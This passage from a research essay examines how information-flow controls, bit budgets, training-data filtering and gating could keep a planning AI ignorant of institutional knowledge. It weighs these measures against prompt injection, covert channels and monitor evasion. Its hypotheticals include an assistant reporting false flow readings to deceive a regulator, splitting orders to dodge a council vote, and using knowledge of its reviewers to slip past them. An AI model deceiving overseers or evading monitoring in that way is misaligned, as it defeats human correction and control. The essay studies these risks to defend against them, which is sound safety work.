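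Denning's theory covers this case. In two early systems Denning describes, every running program has a clearance p and may read data of class a only if a → p. The planning model would have clearance for technical data only, and separate software would handle the rest.

The existing designs would need several changes, because they mainly label incoming text by whether it is trusted. The developer here wants to withhold even trustworthy text, such as the Water Office's official page. Trident passes content from trusted sources to its planning model, and in its AgentDojo tests FIDES hid only untrusted data. Both also treat the user's request as trusted, so if an engineer mentions the council in a request, no label keeps that mention from the model.

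The developer would also have to remove the model's option to open a variable. When users could approve actions on ReplanInject, the FIDES planning model read free text derived from untrusted data in 73 or 90 percent of runs, depending on the model. That can be acceptable for security because later actions then need approval, but approval doesn't keep the model ignorant of text it has already read.

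Even the name of a hidden variable can reveal information. FIDES names variables after the tool and the field they came from, as in "read_emails_0.subject". A variable named "supplier_quote_0.price" would reveal to the pump assistant that suppliers give quotes and that quotes contain prices, but a neutral name such as "item 4" would not.

Writing the questions is another difficulty. Trident's planning model can generate the question "Does this email contain an invoice?" because it has a concept of invoices. The pump assistant lacks that concept, so a person would have to write the permitted questions in advance, in purely technical terms.

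### Eight grades from a supplier database

Suppose the assistant has to choose a bearing. It sends the required size, load and speed to a separate program, which looks for matching products in the supplier database. The program compares their price, delivery date and approvals with the client's rules. It then returns a grade from 0 (do not use) to 7 (best choice) to the assistant, without the reasons for it.

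A choice among eight grades carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so 1,000 calls carry at most 3,000 bits, or 375 bytes. That is enough for a short paragraph of plain text or 300 spending limits of 10 bits each. Predictable grades would carry less, but the developer cannot rely on the assistant to ask only about bearings with predictable grades.

*Trident* therefore counts the maximum information each answer could carry, which is log₂ of the number of permitted values, plus one bit if the call's success or failure could reveal anything. A call for a grade would use four bits, so a budget of 40 bits would allow ten calls. If the trusted inputs and all random choices are fixed, untrusted data can produce at most 2ᴮ different sequences of actions under a total budget of B bits. *Trident* gives a proof of this bound, checked in Lean. When B is zero, untrusted data cannot affect the sequence, which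 is a form of noninterference.

This guarantee concerns what untrusted text can make the agent do. It does not promise secrecy. But the same counting can limit what the planning model learns, provided that all institutional information passes through the meter. With B bits, the model can receive at most 2ᴮ different series of answers. It can make one guess for each series, so if a fact has N equally likely values, its chance of guessing the right one is at most

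2ᴮ / N.

If a spending limit has 1,000 possible values, the chance of guessing it is at most 1.6 percent after one call and 25.6 percent after two. After three calls, the formula allows any chance up to 100 percent. A bearing's grade would normally reveal far less about a manager's limit than the formula allows, but an information budget alone can protect a small fact only if the budget is tiny.

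Such a budget would interfere with ordinary work. The median ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for successes and failures, depending on the model. In an estimate based on replaying Trident's recorded runs, limiting each of these to 32 bits lowered completion under attack from 54.2 to 49.0 percent with GPT-4.1, and by 8 to 15 points with the other models. A realistic budget could keep out long documents, but something as short as a single spending limit could still get through.

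The budget also has to last as long as the assistant's memory. Trident sets its budgets for a single task, so an assistant that kept notes could collect 40 bits today and 40 more tomorrow. FIDES has a similar limitation, since it erases its labels at the end of each run. *MemLineage* (2026) attaches labels to the memory entries, so they persist into later sessions. Assistants that share notes would also need a shared budget, which Trident supports.

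### Release rules

Before the assistant starts work, the developer can write rules for what the planning model may receive from each tool. Ordinary software can then apply those rules.

| What the tool produces | What the planning model receives | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of sale | The name "item 4" | 0 bits |
| Success or an error message | "OK" or "FAIL" | 1 bit |
| Price, stock and delivery date | One of eight grades | 3 bits |
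| A price from $1 to $1,000 | The price in whole dollars | 10 bits |
| Approval status of 20 bearings | A list of the approved ones | 20 bits |
| Prices of 20 bearings | All 20, sorted by price | 61 bits |

The last two rows can leak information even though the assistant receives only bearings it already knew about. There are 2²⁰ ways to remove some bearings from a list of 20, and about 2⁶¹ ways to sort them, so sorting by price can reveal more than stating one of the prices. A safer program would keep the list in its original order and return only the best bearing, which reveals at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits.

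A limit on the number of releases does not control what they contain. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an agent may send only one message per run. A planted instruction makes it send a password reset code first, and the limit then blocks the message the user wanted. A limit on the pump assistant's releases would likewise need a list of the fields it may release.

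The rules also need a procedure for exceptions, such as when a design cannot proceed without a delivery date. Prudentia lets users vouch for untrusted data, but Kolluri and colleagues decided against a general option to release confidential data. They preferred to have users approve individual actions, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. The pump assistant's engineer could likewise approve one date and discard the context when the task is finished.

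Some tasks can be done without releasing any tool output to the assistant. The assistant could design 20 pumps and rank them by efficiency, and a separate program could send the engineer the highest-ranked one the client can buy. If the assistant never hears which one that was, it learns nothing from the database. However, it has to produce 20 designs instead of one, and it cannot improve a design that the program skipped.

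### How institutional knowledge could still get through

Someone has to label which text is institutional. Existing systems can often take labels from records, such as an email's sender and recipients. Subject matter is harder to label because institutional and technical details are often mixed. A classifier would miss some institutional passages, and the budget would not count them. Costa and colleagues warn that relying on probabilistic detectors like this can weaken the guarantees. It would be safer to restrict everything by default and release only named technical fields, such as load rating and diameter. Mistakes would then usually withhold useful information rather than reveal institutional information.

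Bits also measure only the choice among possible answers, not what the answers mean. If grade 0 came with the explanation "needs council approval", an assistant would learn from the tool's description that councils exist, without using any of the bit budget. Neutral grades avoid this, although the assistant could still infer a hidden rule from a pattern in the grades, as it could from a client's rejections.

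Error messages often leak information. When a call fails, a database might return "quote expired, supplier contract ended". Denning noted that a program can also cause violations on purpose so that its owner can read a secret from the record of failed operations. Suppressing the record solves this but makes debugging harder. The pump assistant's developer could keep the full record for engineers and give the planning model only "FAIL".

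Timing can reveal information too. If the program takes nine seconds for bearings that need a regulator's approval and two seconds for others, the delay reveals a bit that is not included in the budget. Denning's theory does not cover such covert channels, and FIDES does not cover timing. A language model can detect a delay only if it has access to a clock or the software adds times to its context, so the developer could remove the clock and the times, or return every answer after ten seconds.

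The assistant might also learn something from the branch the separate program takes. For example, if the program requests a new design only when the first is too expensive, the request reveals something about the price. FIDES does not prevent such implicit flows. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive, because it would forbid many ordinary tool calls after an agent had read anything confidential. The pump assistant's developer could instead count one bit of disclosed information for every point at which the program may or may not ask for another design.

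Free-text fields cannot have a useful budget, because a single comment field can hold a whole purchasing guide. The model that reads the database could also add a remark about permits from its own knowledge, as a report-writing tool might. Long numbers are a smaller problem, but six digits can still carry about 20 bits. The developer could round technical values to the precision the design needs and keep all free text sealed.

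Finally, some tasks require the withheld fact. Grades are enough to choose a pump that the client can buy, but not to write a letter to the council explaining why the pump costs more than last year's. Another model could write the letter, but then the system as a whole would have the knowledge withheld from the planning model. Trident's failures are somewhat encouraging, because its developers read the records of 48 failed runs and found only one that failed because it needed sealed text. In 27 of the runs, the planning model had chosen the wrong record, value or tool. But Trident's planning models knew what invoices and payments were, so they could infer more from a short answer than the pump assistant could.

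### The closest existing systems

Nobody seems to have built or tested a system of this kind to keep a planning model ignorant of a subject. *PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest. It protects private files from a planning model that runs on another company's servers. Local software turns each file into a short record with fixed fields, such as its type, its general role, and whether it is small, medium or large. The planning model receives only these records and chooses from a list of permitted operations, and the local software carries out the chosen ones.

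PlanTwin also gives each file a budget of points. Revealing a file's type uses 0.5 points, its role 2 points and a link to another file 3 points, and the software refuses any release that would exceed the file's budget. The point values are judgments about how identifying each field is, and Yu and colleagues do not present them as a mathematical guarantee.

On 60 invented tasks, none of the passwords, names and other sensitive items reached the planning models. With Kimi K2.5, plans scored 0.808 out of 1, against 0.843 when the model was given the original files. Plans made with ordinary redaction software were slightly better, at 0.887, but the software let through 16.5 percent of the sensitive items. A planning model can evidently make useful plans from a few categories, at least when it already understands them.

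Trident measures more directly what reaches the planning model. Each planted instruction in ReplanInject was about 428 characters long, and the unprotected agent typically received nearly all of it. Trident's planning models never received a piece longer than 46 characters, and every piece of 24 characters or more also appeared in runs without an attack or in the planning model's own proposals. The separation therefore kept the planted text out, though the team was looking for planted instructions and did not test what the models had learned.

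PlanTwin's main privacy test has the same limitation, because it checked whether sensitive items appeared in what the model received. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the links between files might still reveal how an organization is structured, and do not assume they can eliminate this risk. That structure is part of what the pump assistant's developer wants to hide. A suitable test would give the assistant 1,000 grades and then ask it what limits the clients' spending, who approves it, and when.

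## Arguments over whether exclusion at training time still matters

The pump assistant's developer could filter its training data, freeze its weights, fix its document collection and limit what each tool returns. Researchers disagree about whether the filtering is worth its cost, partly because they have different dangers in mind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A misaligned system is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first three dangers apply directly to the pump assistant:

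| Danger | Example | Likely effect of leaving institutions out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Careless user | An engineer builds from a plan that omits the permit | Harmful, because the assistant cannot warn anyone |
| Malicious user | A buyer wants restricted chemicals and sets up a false company | Small, because the buyer already knows what a company is |
| Misaligned system | The assistant tries to get a bad design past its reviewers | Possibly large, for as long as the ignorance lasts |

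Ignorance may also make a model easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of training data. Even after safety training, the filtered models were sometimes more vulnerable to certain attacks than unfiltered ones. Both teams suggested that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. This is probably true of bribes, since an assistant that had never read about them might treat one as an ordinary budget item.

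### Redundancy

Anthropic did not choose filtering training data as its defense against chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at the company, explains that removing only text directly about these weapons had a fairly small effect, and that removing enough to make a large difference would probably have made the models much less useful for science. He also expects filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools.

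One reader took that last point further, arguing that even a perfect filter leaves the knowledge within reach of an agent that can search. The developer therefore needs either a model that chooses not to use the knowledge or software that monitors the model's behavior. The reader concluded that a developer who has either of these no longer needs the filter.

The evidence on how much filtering achieves is mixed. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on standard benchmarks. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that its method became more effective as models grew. Wei gave no figures, and a member of the *Deep Ignorance* team asked for details that could change the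 conclusion, including how sophisticated the filter was and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects.

A simple calculation shows when the redundancy argument holds. Let w be the probability that the weights supply a certain piece of knowledge, and c the probability that some runtime channel does. If the two are independent, the system lacks the knowledge with probability

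(1 − w)(1 − c).

Excluding a concept requires both filtering the training data and restricting the channels that could supply the concept later. Suppose w is the probability that the system learned the concept in training, and c is the probability that a channel supplies it afterwards. If c is 1, filtering achieves nothing. An ordinary model already has the concept of a permit, so w is 1 and restricting the channels achieves nothing unless the data is also filtered. If filtering lowers w to 0.05, the system remains ignorant 9.5 percent of the time when c is 0.9, and 85.5 percent of the time when c is 0.1. Restricting the channels may be enough for a specific fact such as one district's spending limit, because an ordinary model probably never learned it.

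The reader's argument about monitoring is harder to answer, because a monitor can stop a dangerous plan wherever the knowledge came from. But monitors miss some plans. If a monitor misses 5 percent of dangerous plans and exclusion independently prevents half of them, the share that gets through falls to 2.5 percent. Exclusion may help most when a system is trying to avoid its monitor. A search for the names of its reviewers would appear in a log, so the system might have to rely on what it already knows.

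### Gating

Filtering gives a developer some control over how knowledge returns. If a model has to fetch sensitive knowledge from a database reserved for trusted users, as O'Brien and colleagues propose, each request passes through software that can log it, refuse it or check who is asking. After an incident, investigators could use the log to see which documents the model had read before it acted. They could not trace its use of knowledge stored in the weights as easily.

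Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to remove knowledge from inside the model. Researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, confined each sensitive subject to its own group of neurons, much as Shilov and colleagues had done with biology. Deleting a group removed its subject about as effectively as filtering the training data, and the resulting model resisted retraining about as well. With four subjects, each on or off, a single training run produced 16 possible versions of the model.

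The method worked as well as filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap between results with the neurons switched on and off widened as the models grew. But the tests measured only how well the models predicted text, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products. Anthropic warns that some knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly, which seems especially likely for knowledge of institutions. A database allows finer control, because developers can release a single document, while switching on a group of neurons releases the whole subject.

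Gates work best when few requests need them. If an assistant reads 1,000 documents a day and one in 10,000 contains hazardous biology, a reviewer has to examine one document every ten days. If three in ten mention a price, a company or an approval, the reviewer has to examine 300 a day. These rates are invented, but they show why a gate for institutional knowledge would probably have to either rely on software, which makes mistakes, or block many ordinary engineering documents.

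The developer also has to control the gate, which is impossible once anyone can download the model's weights. According to O'Brien, the robust solution for such models would be to prevent them from learning the knowledge or reasoning about it in context, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

Even a well-run gate may not protect against a misaligned AI. If it checks only the user's identity, it can stop a malicious user, but when a trusted engineer opens the purchasing guide, a misaligned assistant learns its contents too. Conversely, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

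### Added help

The observation by O'Brien and colleagues that people could use a search tool without the model is an argument about how much help the model adds. For a malicious person, that help is

P(harm | person, search and model) − P(harm | person and search).

A model with search adds almost nothing when a person needs one easily found fact, but it may add much more when the work takes hundreds of searches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their agent could save an investigator hours on each forum user. The premise that a model with search adds little is therefore empirical, and it becomes weaker as agents improve.

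For a system acting on its own, the relevant difference is

P(harm | system and search) − P(harm | system alone).

Information that people can easily look up may still be unavailable to an AI system. The council's rules may be on a public website, but an assistant without web access has no knowledge of them. Even where the added-help argument is right about human misuse, it gives no reason to let an untrusted system search the web.

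The argument also suggests that excluding knowledge of institutions offers little protection against malicious users, because most people already know how to order goods or register a company, or can find out. Withholding knowledge of biology could deprive a malicious user of much more, since few people know how to alter a virus.

### Disposition

A more hopeful argument is that a system without the concept of an institution will form no plans involving one. A planner chooses

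best plan = argmax E[value of a], over all plans a in A,

where A is the set of plans it can represent. If A contains no plan that involves misleading a council, the planner cannot choose one, however useful it would be.

Rohin Shah, who led the research on the robot and the vase, made a similar case for science-only systems in a conversation with Scott Garrabrant, co-author of *Thoughts on Human Models*. To betray its overseers successfully, a system has to predict their actions, which is hard if it knows nothing about people. Shah mostly accepted this for systems somewhat more capable than humans, but for far more capable systems, Shah was more worried about the science-only approach than about human supervision. A system with goals may seek more resources and so have a reason to study the outside world, and once it started, it could learn about people quickly.

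General reasoning about other agents may be enough to form a harmful plan. Suppose the assistant notices that something shuts down its pumps whenever the reported flow exceeds 5 liters per second. It could keep pumping 6 but report 4.9, deceiving a regulator without having any concept of regulation. Garrabrant considers general reasoning about agents dangerous too, though less so than modeling people, and is unsure whether a powerful system could do without such reasoning.

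A single document can also add to the set A. Once the assistant has read that large purchases need a council vote, it can consider splitting an order in two to avoid the vote. But it may know about this option without being inclined to use it. An ordinary model was trained on many stories of people who lobbied, stalled or hid things from officials, while a page of purchasing rules may contain only the rules. Filtering might therefore leave the assistant less inclined to scheme even after it has learned about institutions. No experiment has tested this, and the mixed results of filtering out toxic text are a reason for doubt.

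In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano (2021) considered the related hope that an AI might answer people's questions honestly, instead of telling them what they would accept, if it knew too little to predict them. Christiano thought some information about people would inevitably leak, because human artifacts reveal how people think. Training a system to answer people's questions also gives it enough information to work out how they see the world.

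Christiano worried more broadly about "security through obscurity", in which safety depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. If the system learns a hidden concept, the developer can't replace it as they could a leaked password. Christiano preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood people well, but he thought moderate leaks might be harmless and would reconsider hiding information if other approaches failed.

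### Oversight

Supervision can teach a system about people as well. In a conversation with Garrabrant, Shah first argued that how much a system learns about people depends mainly on its task, and much less on who gives the feedback. Garrabrant replied that overseeing a system conveys a lot about the overseers, even when the task has little to do with people. Shah came to accept this after restating it more precisely, saying that feedback on results can be fairly independent of people, but feedback on the reasoning behind those results reveals how people think.

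Shah guessed, using made-up numbers, that feedback on reasoning might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold, and in a sales system by about 1 percent. The guess illustrates a problem for exclusion, which is that supervision adds proportionally more to a system's knowledge of people when the task teaches it less about them. For example, a reviewer who corrects the pump assistant's plan with "you can't order this before the vote" has told it about votes.

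The developer could give feedback only on results, such as flow and efficiency. Shah objected that this would abandon one of the main ways of making AI safe, and that the system might then come to reason in ways its developers would never have approved. Shah was fairly optimistic that good supervision could prevent manipulation, even if the system learned about people.

Garrabrant was much more pessimistic about supervision. He thought that with twenty years of work, people might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people, but telling legitimate thoughts about people from plans to manipulate them seemed hopeless to him. Exclusion makes the inspector's task easier, because any sign of the forbidden subject is a warning. In the pump example, this would work only until the assistant read an ordinary document that mentioned an approval. After that, the inspector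 would again have to judge what the assistant was thinking about approvals, and why.

Inspectors could also watch the assistant's reasoning without correcting it, and discard any version that failed. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that repeated rejection still favors systems whose flaws the inspectors do not notice. They think this pressure is weaker than when the system itself models human judgment. Choosing one of 20 versions conveys only a few bits of information, far less than a written comment can.

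### Competitiveness

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Garrabrant and Shah, arguing that a system unable to deal with people would be uncompetitive and could not solve the whole problem of making AI safe. Other critics add that someone else might build an unrestricted system a year later. A restricted system could not negotiate a treaty or persuade a rival to stop.

Garrabrant answered that a purely technical breakthrough, perhaps in brain scanning, might change the situation. The plan requires that such a system is possible, that it is safer, and that its technical work would be enough. If these three claims were independent and each had a 30 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be 2.7 percent. Garrabrant thought the plan deserved attention because few people were exploring it, but did not claim it was likely to work. Shah thought an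 approach based on human supervision was more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

Another difficulty is putting the system to good use. Kumar and Garrabrant ask how a system that had mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing would lead to a better future, since people given such power may not use it well. They also suggest that some human abilities worth automating may be hard to separate from information about human preferences.

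Hubinger argues that the competitiveness of narrow systems depends on whether general ones are feasible and economically necessary. General systems are now clearly feasible, and they have strong economic appeal. One commenter on O'Brien's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, for example, wanted developers to remove all programming from training data to make escape harder, but doubted that they would, because coding is one of the main economic reasons for building these systems. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used to filter data took only 0.83 percent of the computing power needed for training. The main drawback of filtering is that the finished model can no longer do some kinds of work.

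This objection is strongest against exclusion as a plan for making the whole world safe. A water utility that buys a restricted pump assistant only needs it to design good pumps at a reasonable cost, and does not expect it to stop anyone else's AI. Shah also favored directing AI toward physics and engineering instead of sales and marketing, but did not think this would solve the larger problem.

### Which premises are empirical

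How much harm a developer should accept from careless users to reduce the danger from a misaligned system is a value judgment. Many of the other disagreements depend on facts that experiments could establish:

| Argument | Empirical premise | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Documents can supply missing concepts as well as facts | Give a model trained without institutions a set of permit rules, with and without a glossary |
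| Gating | Software can recognize institutional content without blocking too much else | Measure its errors on real engineering files |
| Added help | A model with search adds little for a malicious user | Compare people with search alone and people who also have an agent |
| Disposition | A model without the concept makes fewer plans to evade institutions, even after reading one rule | Give filtered and unfiltered models the same goal and rule, and count such plans |
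| Oversight | Feedback on reasoning teaches more about institutions than feedback on results | Train two copies, one with each kind of feedback, and test both |
| Competitiveness | A restricted system is good enough for its job | Compare both kinds of model on the same engineering projects |

People who disagree about filtering training data to prevent one danger may agree about filtering it to prevent another. Wei noted that the costs and benefits could differ for misalignment, and did not rule out filtering papers on AI control, the study of how to prevent untrusted AI systems from causing harm. O'Brien is interested in filtering out knowledge of hacking for a similar reason, since many proposed control measures depend on computer security.

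For the pump assistant, the equivalent would be to withhold how its own developer supervises it, including who reads the logs, how often, and what makes them shut it down. This information appears in few documents, and nobody needs it to design a pump. Excluding it would take far less work and remove far less useful knowledge than excluding prices and permits, and could still make it harder for a misaligned assistant to avoid its reviewers.
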